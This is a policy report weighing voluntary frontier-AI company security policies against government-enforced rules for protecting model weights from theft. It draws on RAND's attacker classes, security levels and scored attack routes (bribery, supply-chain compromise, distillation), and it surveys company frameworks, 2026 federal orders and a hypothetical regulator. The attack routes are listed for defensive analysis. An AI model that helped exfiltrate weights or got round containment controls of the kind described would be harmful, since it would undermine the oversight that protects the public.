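# Whether voluntary AI company security policies can replace compulsory rules for protecting model weights

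## What model weights are, who might steal them, and what a compliance regime is

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model consists of a very large file of these numbers and a much smaller description of how they fit together, called the architecture. Anyone who has both, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, have a commercial reason to keep these files to themselves. Since 2023, several of them have also published policies promising to tighten security as their models grow more capable. Each company writes its own policy and can change it without outside approval. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about whether such policies are enough or whether the law should require developers to protect their weights.

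Most of the vocabulary of this debate comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) singled out the weights because everything expensive about a model ends up in them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are out of date, but the gap between them explains why theft is attractive, since a thief pays to run the model but not to train it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but many employees have to know it, it is small enough to memorise, and an expert may be able to infer it from the weights.

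Thieves can also steal know-how, such as training techniques. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a stolen weight file works at once, whereas a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The technique may be worth more in the long run because it carries over to later models. It is also much harder to guard, because a researcher can reveal it in conversation, while stealing weights means moving terabytes of data, which a defender has some chance of noticing.

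### Where the copies are, and what counts as theft

A company cannot lock its weights away, because it has to use them. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection. The model is trained on a computing cluster, and researchers then modify and test it. Employees use it for the company's own work, and customers reach it over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which takes in questions and returns answers. Sometimes another organisation runs the model on its own premises, so the file leaves the developer's buildings. Commercial service causes most of the difficulty, because a model that must answer customers at any hour cannot sit on an isolated network. But few of the people who work with a model need to read the raw file, and a developer can give the rest an interface that makes the file hard to copy.

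Weight theft is the unauthorised copying or transfer of the weights file by an outsider or an insider. It differs from misuse through a product, such as talking a chatbot into helping with a crime. In that case the model stays on the developer's servers, where the company can filter requests, keep records and close the account. A thief who runs a stolen copy faces none of these restraints.

Distillation is closer to theft. The copier asks a model a great many questions and trains a second model on the answers, so that the second model gains some of the first one's ability without any of its weights. RAND describes its subject as "theft, copying, or mimicry" and lists distillation among its routes of attack. It also lists model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's responses. It is better for a rule to treat distillation separately, because guards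 and locked server rooms can't prevent it. The copier gets the answers through the service that customers pay for, so a developer has to limit and monitor queries instead.

In an open release, a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that securing any particular copy then has no value. Rules against weight theft therefore matter only for models that developers keep closed. Whether a model is too dangerous to publish is a separate decision.

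### Who might steal weights, and how

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation rather than by motive or nationality. It pairs each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used these definitions in 2026.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation (upper bound) | Typical members | Matching level |
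|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited training, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus the resources of a state | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
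| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The budgets rise steeply, and attackers also gain state powers between OC3 and OC4. A state can intercept communications and give its agents legal cover, which no criminal gang can get on the same terms. Insiders belong to OC3, so a company that has reached only SL2 has not yet dealt with the threat from its own staff, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that stage.

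RAND's team drew on published evidence and on interviews with about thirty experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It identified 38 routes of attack in nine groups, and estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each route. The scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). One route from each group illustrates the range of scores.

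| Group | Example | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | Exploiting flaws in its code | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a less secure extra copy | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Distillation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
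| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Physical access | Reaching the sensitive machines directly | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain | Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery | 1 | 4 | 5 |

RAND's figures estimate how likely each route is to bring an attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. RAND assumed a victim with only the ordinary defences of an average technology company, so the figures are not the odds that a particular company will lose its weights. They are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about spies, break-ins and the abilities of states.

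A rule would have to protect weights against repeated attempts by different routes. The assessment's scores describe one attempt, but attackers can try again. If ten independent attempts each had a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 89 per cent, and RAND believes that the leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. Attackers also need only one route to work. Excellent software does not make up for an engineer who takes a bribe, or for a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, so a company that does most things well may still be easy to rob.

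### What the security levels ask for

RAND defined each level by the attackers that a system could probably stop. A system at SL3, for example, can "likely thwart" an OC3 attacker. RAND's benchmark for each level lists the measures that such a system would probably need at a minimum. RAND generally adds a defence against a route of attack at the lowest level whose attackers have a better than 20 per cent chance of using that route. The levels are cumulative. RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels, and at SL5 it says only that one "could plausibly" claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

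SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, multifactor authentication and encrypted storage. At SL3 a company assumes the attacker is already inside or has access nobody foresaw. It keeps the weights in a few central places and reduces the number of people who can access them. Those people work through restricted interfaces, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also runs a programme to detect disloyal employees and pays an elite outside team to attack its systems. These measures are demanding, but a company that adopted them would still be recognisable as a technology company.

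At SL5, all weights except the copies in commercial service sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even authorised staff cannot carry much data out of the room. Nobody has unsupervised access. The company writes its own critical software and hardware or buys them from a handful of exceptionally trusted suppliers, and it protects the weights to a standard equivalent to that for top-secret government information. If a fault stops the service, engineers may not plug in an outside device to fix it, because security comes before availability. Under RAND's benchmarks, an attacker would have to defeat two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

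Nearly all the experts accepted the benchmarks for the two lowest levels, but they disagreed profoundly about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They argued most about the measures that would most reduce productivity, such as a requirement to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable for the time being, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that it is now possible to build SL5 facilities for running trained models in a limited set of uses.

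RAND left open which security level each model should meet. It also stated that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A security level is a benchmark that a company can adopt, adapt or ignore.

### What turns a standard into an obligation

In a later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) asked what else would be needed to require companies to meet such a yardstick. They compared the security regimes of several American sectors, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and card payments, and found the same four elements in each, though their strength varied.

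A compliance regime needs a leading body, which may be a government agency, an industry consortium or a mixture of the two. That body must have the authority to impose rules, the expertise to judge whether a control is adequate and enough staff to carry out inspections. Without these, the other three elements of the regime have little effect in practice.

A compliance regime also needs requirements, which can be prescriptive or outcome-based. A prescriptive standard specifies a control and how to install it, while an outcome-based standard specifies a result and lets the company choose the method. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. Requiring a perimeter fence at every site makes little sense on an open campus, where good locks and access lists for that building would achieve more. For weights, a prescriptive rule might require a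 hardware security key for every person with access, and an outcome-based rule might require that no single employee be able to copy the file. Prescriptive rules are easy to check, but also easy to satisfy without thinking. Outcome-based rules suit different companies better, but the examiner has to understand security well enough to dispute a company's answer. Regimes can also set stricter requirements for companies that present more risk, and many combine these approaches. In RAND's framework, for example, the levels are outcomes and the benchmarks come close to prescriptions.

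The third element is verification. The weakest form is self-attestation, in which a company signs a statement that it complies. Stronger forms include incident reports with spot checks, automated scans, and audits or inspections by outsiders. Mitch and colleagues concluded from their cases that even well-meaning organisations may fall short without independent checks.

The last part of a compliance regime is enforcement. A regulator can fine a company or, in extreme cases, seek criminal charges. A body that grants something valuable, such as a licence, contract or certificate, can withdraw it. It can also publish the names of companies that do not comply.

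Arrangements described as "voluntary" differ in who performs each of these functions. Under a private policy, the company writes the requirements, checks its own work and decides what happens if the work falls short. A public pledge also lets customers, journalists and employees compare the company's conduct with its words, and the company may be embarrassed if the two differ. But the company still writes the pledge and can revise it, and unless a law penalizes breaking the pledge, embarrassment is the only enforcement. Mitch and colleagues therefore exclude self-regulation from their category of compliance regimes, even where companies cooperate closely with government.

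A voluntary but binding scheme leaves the company less control. In the industry-led certification that Mitch and colleagues sketch, a developer registers its model and assesses itself, an outside auditor examines it, a committee reviews the result, and a public register lists those who pass. A company that later fails must correct the fault or publicly lose its certificate. Once a company joins, it cannot change the terms alone. It can presumably still leave, so how strongly the scheme binds it depends on how valuable the certificate is.

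Under a compulsory regime, developers that meet the threshold cannot opt out, as in the government scheme that the same report outlines. A regime can be compulsory even if officials don't write the technical rules, and a government agency can run a voluntary scheme, such as one that only companies seeking federal business need to enter. A statute also doesn't supply the four elements by itself. A law with vague requirements and no inspectors might do less for security than a strict certificate that customers insist on.

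### What it would mean for a policy to replace a rule

In this report, saying that company policies can *substitute* for compulsory rules means that the policies would provide comparable security on four counts: coverage, protection, checking and durability. This is a stronger claim than saying that the two can coexist or that a good policy is better than none.

Coverage comes first because a thief can choose which company to rob. If four developers have models of similar ability and three guard them well, the fourth is the easiest target. Coverage should therefore be judged by the least careful company whose weights are worth stealing, even if that company has published no policy. Protection depends on which attackers the measures would stop, and a company with many controls may still be only at SL2. A policy designed to stop criminals cannot replace a rule designed to stop foreign intelligence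 services, even if the company follows the policy faithfully.

Checking means verification by someone the company does not control and who is free to report bad news. A company can arrange much of this voluntarily by hiring auditors or inviting official teams to attack its systems, but the company usually decides what they examine and who reads the findings.

Durability is the hardest of the four to judge in advance. When security costs little or also protects the company's own secrets, a policy and a law may produce the same behaviour. Their effects differ when a safeguard would delay a release, slow the researchers down or turn away revenue while a competitor carries on. Mitch and colleagues see no assurance that developers would keep to their stated policies in that situation. Compulsory rules may not last either, since a legislature can weaken a statute and a government can leave an agency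 short of staff. The comparison should therefore consider how companies actually keep their policies and how governments would actually run the rules.

Mitch and colleagues rate government standards high and self-regulation low, both on the security each would achieve and on the likelihood that companies would comply. These ratings are informed judgements, because the researchers had too little public data on how well companies resist attack under regulation to say which kind of regime produces the best security. They also expected government standards to impose the heaviest costs on the industry. Someone could therefore accept that voluntary policies can't replace compulsory rules and still prefer the policies, because they think the extra security isn't worth the cost. Whether policies can replace rules may also depend on the security level. Companies have their own reasons to keep out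 thieves and rivals, so policies might do as well as law at SL2 or SL3 and still fall short at SL5, where the precautions cost far more and much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people.

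## The case that companies' own security policies are enough

People who would leave weight security to developers argue that a developer has a reason to guard its weights even without a law, because it loses much of what it paid for in training if a competitor obtains them. The Biden White House based the first public promises on this reasoning. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They promised to limit access to people whose work required it and to run an insider-threat programme in line with how they protected their most valuable trade secrets. The Trump administration has kept the premise. In the accord that Trump signed with six companies in September 2026, the signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western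 Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

Defenders add that developers know best how to protect their own weights. A developer knows where its copies are, which employees need them and which controls would stop its service from working, and an official would have to learn all this from the company. RAND's experts could not agree on the measures against the strongest attackers, so an agency that wrote them into a rule today would be taking sides in an open technical dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* quotes a reaction from the security industry by Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the company Cowbell: "The government simply isn't equipped to meaningfully oversee frontier AI models on its own."

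The recent record of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests new models, lends Gupta some support. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) noted that CAISI has no permanent legal standing and that its appointed director lost the job after four days, when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. But CAISI had also completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, which suggests that an agency can acquire technical staff. Those assessments covered what models can do and how their safeguards fail, though, and inspecting a data centre takes different skills. A shortage of government expertise is as much a reason to borrow experts as to leave the companies alone, and Gupta himself proposed a public-private body, funded by the developers and backed by regulatory authority.

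Companies can also change their controls faster than a regulator can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable". In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released Version 3.0 of the policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework". Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, less than five months later. An agency that had to consult the public on each change could hardly have kept that pace. In 2023 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation in Washington, argued for voluntary standards, industry best practice and existing law over licensing on the grounds that they can keep up with the technology. If attackers find a new technique, a company can respond that week, while a company under an outdated rule may have to keep a control that no longer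 helps. But companies can loosen controls just as quickly, so speed is an argument for voluntary policies only while companies use it to become stricter.

The most influential argument in Washington concerns competition with foreign developers, above all in China. An American rule binds only companies within American jurisdiction. If it forces them to let fewer researchers access a model, or to keep their best systems off ordinary networks, their work slows down and a foreign rival catches up. Those who see the American lead as a matter of national security conclude that the rule would do security more harm than good. Trump made the general point in the opening lines of his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, where he attributed the country's lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

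Theft can also end a lead, and faster than paperwork can. The same order lists protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" among its aims. Both sides therefore want to preserve the lead, but they disagree about how much a rule would slow developers and how much theft it would prevent. The competitive argument is weak against measures such as multifactor authentication, which hardly delay anyone. It is much stronger against the isolation and staffing limits of SL5, RAND's highest security level, which would hinder research for an uncertain benefit.

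Some officials also fear that new rules would protect the largest developers from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that form a "moat" against rivals, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But he has also opened an investigation of several AI developers and says the FTC will enforce existing law strictly. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the administration's AI task force, expects governance to develop through dialogue. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that he pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. That comparison supports compulsory rules more than voluntary policies, because both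 agencies have binding powers over the companies they regulate.

### How a company policy works

The policies in question share a design that spread after a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most capable models. Four more joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also repeated their 2023 promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. Neither the 2023 nor the Seoul text specifies which attackers those safeguards should stop or who should inspect them.

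METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven contain measures to secure weights, with the Korean company Naver the exception, and nine contain explicit capability thresholds, which link a model's abilities to the protection it needs. In its May 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic set a threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI set a similar threshold, which it calls High, at meaningful help for novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats.

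The company then tests whether the model has crossed the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Crossing a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At the next level, Critical, a model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

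At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision, The Decoder reported when the company revised its framework. OpenAI therefore sets the threshold, runs the test, chooses the safeguard and approves the result.

OpenAI used this procedure in August 2026 on Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. The company based this finding on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited Astra and an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring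 and containment throughout training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was tightening network access and permissions in its research systems, had paused its largest planned training run of one kind, and was preparing a new version of the framework.

This is good evidence for the argument from speed. OpenAI took burdensome action within two weeks of getting test results, and it publicly disclosed a finding that no regulator had asked for. It's weaker evidence about theft, because the new controls mainly kept the model from reaching outside systems, although restrictions on network access and permissions also make the weights harder to steal. OpenAI also acted after an embarrassing incident, when doing its duty also helped its reputation.

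### What five companies promise about weights

The policies have similar structures but are meant to stop quite different thieves. The comparison below uses Anthropic's security standard as of May 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the versions of the other three policies that METR catalogued in December 2025.

| Company | Promise about weights | Exclusion or condition |
|---|---|---|
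| Anthropic | Stop criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted hacking by states | Leaves out states that target the company specifically, sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised |
| OpenAI | Apply security controls during development once a model reaches High | Promises no protection against a named class of attacker; may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
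| Google DeepMind | Match roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on the threshold | Presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry; adoption may depend on other developers |
| Meta | Restrict access and prevent theft once a model reaches high or critical risk | At critical risk, only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Prevent theft by a motivated attacker who is not a state | Makes no equivalent promise about states |

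Anthropic was the most explicit about attackers, which makes the gaps in its policy easy to see. Its standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its category for models that need stronger protection, originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, according to its update log, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised. RAND puts insiders with real access in the same class as criminal gangs, OC3, so the wider exclusion leaves out some of the people SL3 should stop. Anthropic's later policy, in force since July 2026, keeps its notes on these levels in an appendix.

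Google DeepMind, by contrast, borrowed RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. By RAND's definitions, SL2 would probably stop a capable individual but not an organised criminal group. xAI's simpler wording nominally covers more attackers, since a motivated attacker who is not a state could include such a group. But xAI attached no list of controls comparable to RAND's benchmarks, so an outsider would struggle to test the claim.

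OpenAI organised its protections around security controls rather than the attackers they should stop. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls on the company to discuss which threats and actors it plans to withstand and which it does not. It also asks for outside audits, or at least the results of attempted break-ins by hired attackers. A company can fairly withhold some details, because a published list of weaknesses would help thieves, but that doesn't justify withholding the class of attacker it plans to withstand, which Anthropic and xAI have both stated.

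OpenAI also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It has a chapter on security risk management and explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current law. Defenders can cite this as evidence that a company doesn't stop at the legal minimum. But once the law imposes some of OpenAI's duties, its conduct no longer shows what a developer would do under a private policy alone.

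METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies, but this was often an intention to explore or arrange oversight. Anthropic's later policy, from July 2026, goes further. It requires risk reports and sets out procedures for choosing outside reviewers, giving them access and deciding what they examine. This is more than self-attestation, though Anthropic still sets the rules for the review.

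The clauses about rivals expose a difficulty. A careful developer bears the burden of its precautions, but society gains little if thieves can steal from a careless rival instead. Google DeepMind gives this reason for treating its security levels as recommendations to the whole industry. To use its clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

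Companies are being candid when they include these clauses, and a promise to hold back forever while others raced ahead might not be believable anyway. But the clauses weaken the case that policies can replace rules, because a policy with such a clause gives the least protection when a careless competitor appears, which is when a common minimum would be most useful. The reasoning behind the clauses is sound for a single company, but it implies that no company can solve the problem alone.

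### The federal approach in 2026

The Trump administration has tried to bring about some coordination between companies without compelling them. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models, and SecureWorld reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar earlier agreements. The White House then decided to go further because Anthropic's Mythos and other models could find and exploit software flaws. Trump withdrew one draft order in May, partly because he thought its review period was too long, and signed a revised one on 2 June.

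Under the order, several agencies must build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The figure in the abandoned draft was 90 days, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026).

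Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause stops officials from using the order to require a licence, but it can't stop Congress from passing a law, and it doesn't repeal powers that agencies already have.

The order does not require developers to protect their weights. Its only security terms for model access apply after a developer gives the government access, which is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The analysis on Mondaq noted that the order left the safeguards for weights to be settled during implementation. Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That could apply to a thief who used AI to steal a model, but the section places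 no requirements on the company whose model was stolen.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, but their support was not an argument against legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wanted safety frameworks to develop "through democratic institutions", with technical expertise and broad consultation.

Few people know whether the resulting framework sets any standard for protecting weights. According to The Default State's *Washington Wants Frontier AI Standards Without Frontier AI Laws*, a newsletter that drew on Financial Times reports, the July negotiations concerned benchmarks, review periods and rules on who may use the models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials had met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen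 it or when companies would start using it. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Later that autumn, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

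The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. That secrecy makes sense, since a published test might show attackers what the government looks for, but keeping the whole framework secret prevents the outside scrutiny that a public pledge allows. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported another complaint, that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right has called for the framework to be published. Ferguson's worry about a moat applies to voluntary rules as well if they favour the companies that helped to write them.

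The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. (Trump now calls AI "super intelligence".) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* listed four commitments. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team must check that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator must assess them independently, and an independent board committee must oversee all of this work.

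Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" and thought it should give people more confidence in the technology. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and called the agreement morally binding. The companies write that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later, and that they will carry them out whether or not anyone requires it. Baker Botts pointed out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or single method of testing.

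None of the four commitments mentions protecting weights from theft, and for weight security this omission matters more than the lack of penalties. The controls address the risk of losing control of a model, so an auditor could confirm that all of them worked even if the company had poor defences against burglars, spies and bribed employees. A conscientious auditor might check those defences too, and the signatories could add weight security without a new agreement because they have promised to meet regularly on standards.

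They had not announced such a step by early December. In October Clayton told CNBC that his task force had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and signatories agreed on when they met on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These milestones do not mention weights. The task force may still address theft in another way, because its reported charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI developers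 to notify the government of security breaches.

### When a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory in practice

Defenders say that companies are legally free to ignore these voluntary measures but cannot do so in practice. The analysis on Mondaq predicted that taking part in the June scheme could prove "closer to de facto mandatory", because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. SecureWorld argued that companies also benefit commercially from letting CAISI test their models, because doing so helps them define what counts as safe AI. On this view, the government gets most of the benefit of a rule without having to write one that may soon be out of date.

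The pressure has already changed at least one company's behaviour. Citing Politico, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic appears to have complied, as it did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. An American official said the request was the policy for every new frontier model, though no statute required the companies to follow it.

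A company can still refuse. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic declined to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", according to SecureWorld. The dispute had nothing to do with theft, but it shows that a company can resist considerable informal pressure from the government and find protection in court. If officials pressed a developer to isolate its weights at great expense, the developer could resist in the same way, and would have a strong commercial reason to.

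A developer's agreement to delay a foreign test is also weak evidence that it would obey a demand for SL4 or SL5. Waiting for an American review is a small burden, while rebuilding its computing systems could slow its research for years. Informal pressure depends on what the officials in office care about, and so far they have cared mostly about hacking by AI models and about who sees those models first. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary programmes can work, "but only when they create real accountability". Her example was the reporting of software flaws to the software's makers, which matured once companies had set up proper channels, timelines and legal protection for the people who reported them. The federal arrangements for AI have timelines for reviews and audits, but as far as the public can tell, they have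 no agreed requirement for protecting weights that anyone could hold a company to.

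## The case for security standards enforced by government

Advocates of government standards want a law that sets how well developers must protect their weights and gives an agency the power to check. They argue that a theft can harm people outside the company. A developer whose weights are stolen loses part of its lead over competitors, but if the thief uses the model to build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, the victims had no say in how well the company guarded it. Mitch and colleagues see the same pattern in the chemical and nuclear industries, where the public suffers most of the harm from a disaster and an operator's own interest therefore leads to too little protection. For weights, the share of the harm that falls on outsiders depends on what a stolen model would let a thief do and how much its owner would lose, and there is little evidence on either. Mitch and colleagues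 concede that there is little precedent for a private company's security lapse in AI doing significant harm to society, so this premise is largely a forecast for now.

Supporters of government standards argue that competition further discourages developers from improving security. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each would need three months to rebuild its systems securely. If only one does so, the other releases its next model first. Each therefore has a reason to wait, even if both would prefer that they both rebuild. A rule that binds both removes this disadvantage, because neither falls behind the other. Former employees of leading developers have described a lax attitude to security that came from a wish not to slow down, but their testimony does not measure how strong this pressure is in practice.

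Hardly anyone disputes that outsiders cannot see a developer's security controls. A developer can publish a list of them, but customers can't tell whether they work and so have little reason to pay more for a well-guarded model. Government officials can't tell either unless the company gives them access. This is a reason for independent verification, but companies can pay for that voluntarily. It justifies compulsory rules only if companies don't do so or choose lenient examiners.

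A company that writes its own security policy can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it widened the exclusion for insiders. Showing that companies tend to lower protection just when it becomes expensive would require evidence from their record. Legislatures weaken laws too, but they do it in public, and a company can't weaken a law on its own in the week before a launch.

If all of this is true, private policies leave the public exposed. To show that an agency would do better, advocates must also show that the government can write a workable standard, hire people who understand it, and enforce it without doing more damage than the thefts would have done. Defenders of company policies focus most of their criticism on whether the government can do this. Advocates cannot answer them with a general appeal to regulation, but they might with a detailed scheme, because critics can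 then say which part would fail.

### How RAND's SAFE-AI plan would work

The most detailed scheme is a hypothetical one that Mitch and colleagues call SAFE-AI. Congress would first pass a law turning CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing office, into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. The institute would set security requirements, inspect developers and punish violations. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its major decisions.

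The board would also sort developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. RAND gives these thresholds as examples.

| Operations used in training | What the developer must do | How the institute checks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 | Write a security plan that meets a prescriptive baseline and also outcome-based standards against attackers backed by states | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
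| 10^23 to 10^26 | Write a security plan that meets the baseline | Yearly audit |
| Fewer than 10^23 | Register the model and meet the baseline | Self-certification |

The baseline could correspond roughly to SL3, and the outcome-based standards to SL3 and SL4. One such standard might require a developer to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or tampering with its weights. Even this regime, the strictest of RAND's options for the industry as a whole, would not require SL5.

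An imaginary developer, Larkfield, has annual revenue of $4 billion and is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It registers the training run through a secure portal, giving the estimated number of operations and the source of its computing power, and the institute places it in the top tier. Larkfield then looks for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, and writes a plan for meeting each standard. The institute reviews the plan and inspects the company. From then on, Larkfield scans its networks regularly and sends in the results. Every quarter it reports minor incidents and figures such as how long it took to detect them. It must report any unauthorised access to a critical system within 72 hours of discovering it.

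A year later Larkfield fails an audit. Its plan lists two locations for the weights, but inspectors learn from engineers about a third copy, which was left on a research server after an experiment and which forty people can read. A penetration team from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, authorized to attack the company, gets into the same server from outside. Neither discovery depended on Larkfield volunteering information. An employee could also have told the institute about the copy in confidence, and the law would forbid Larkfield to retaliate.

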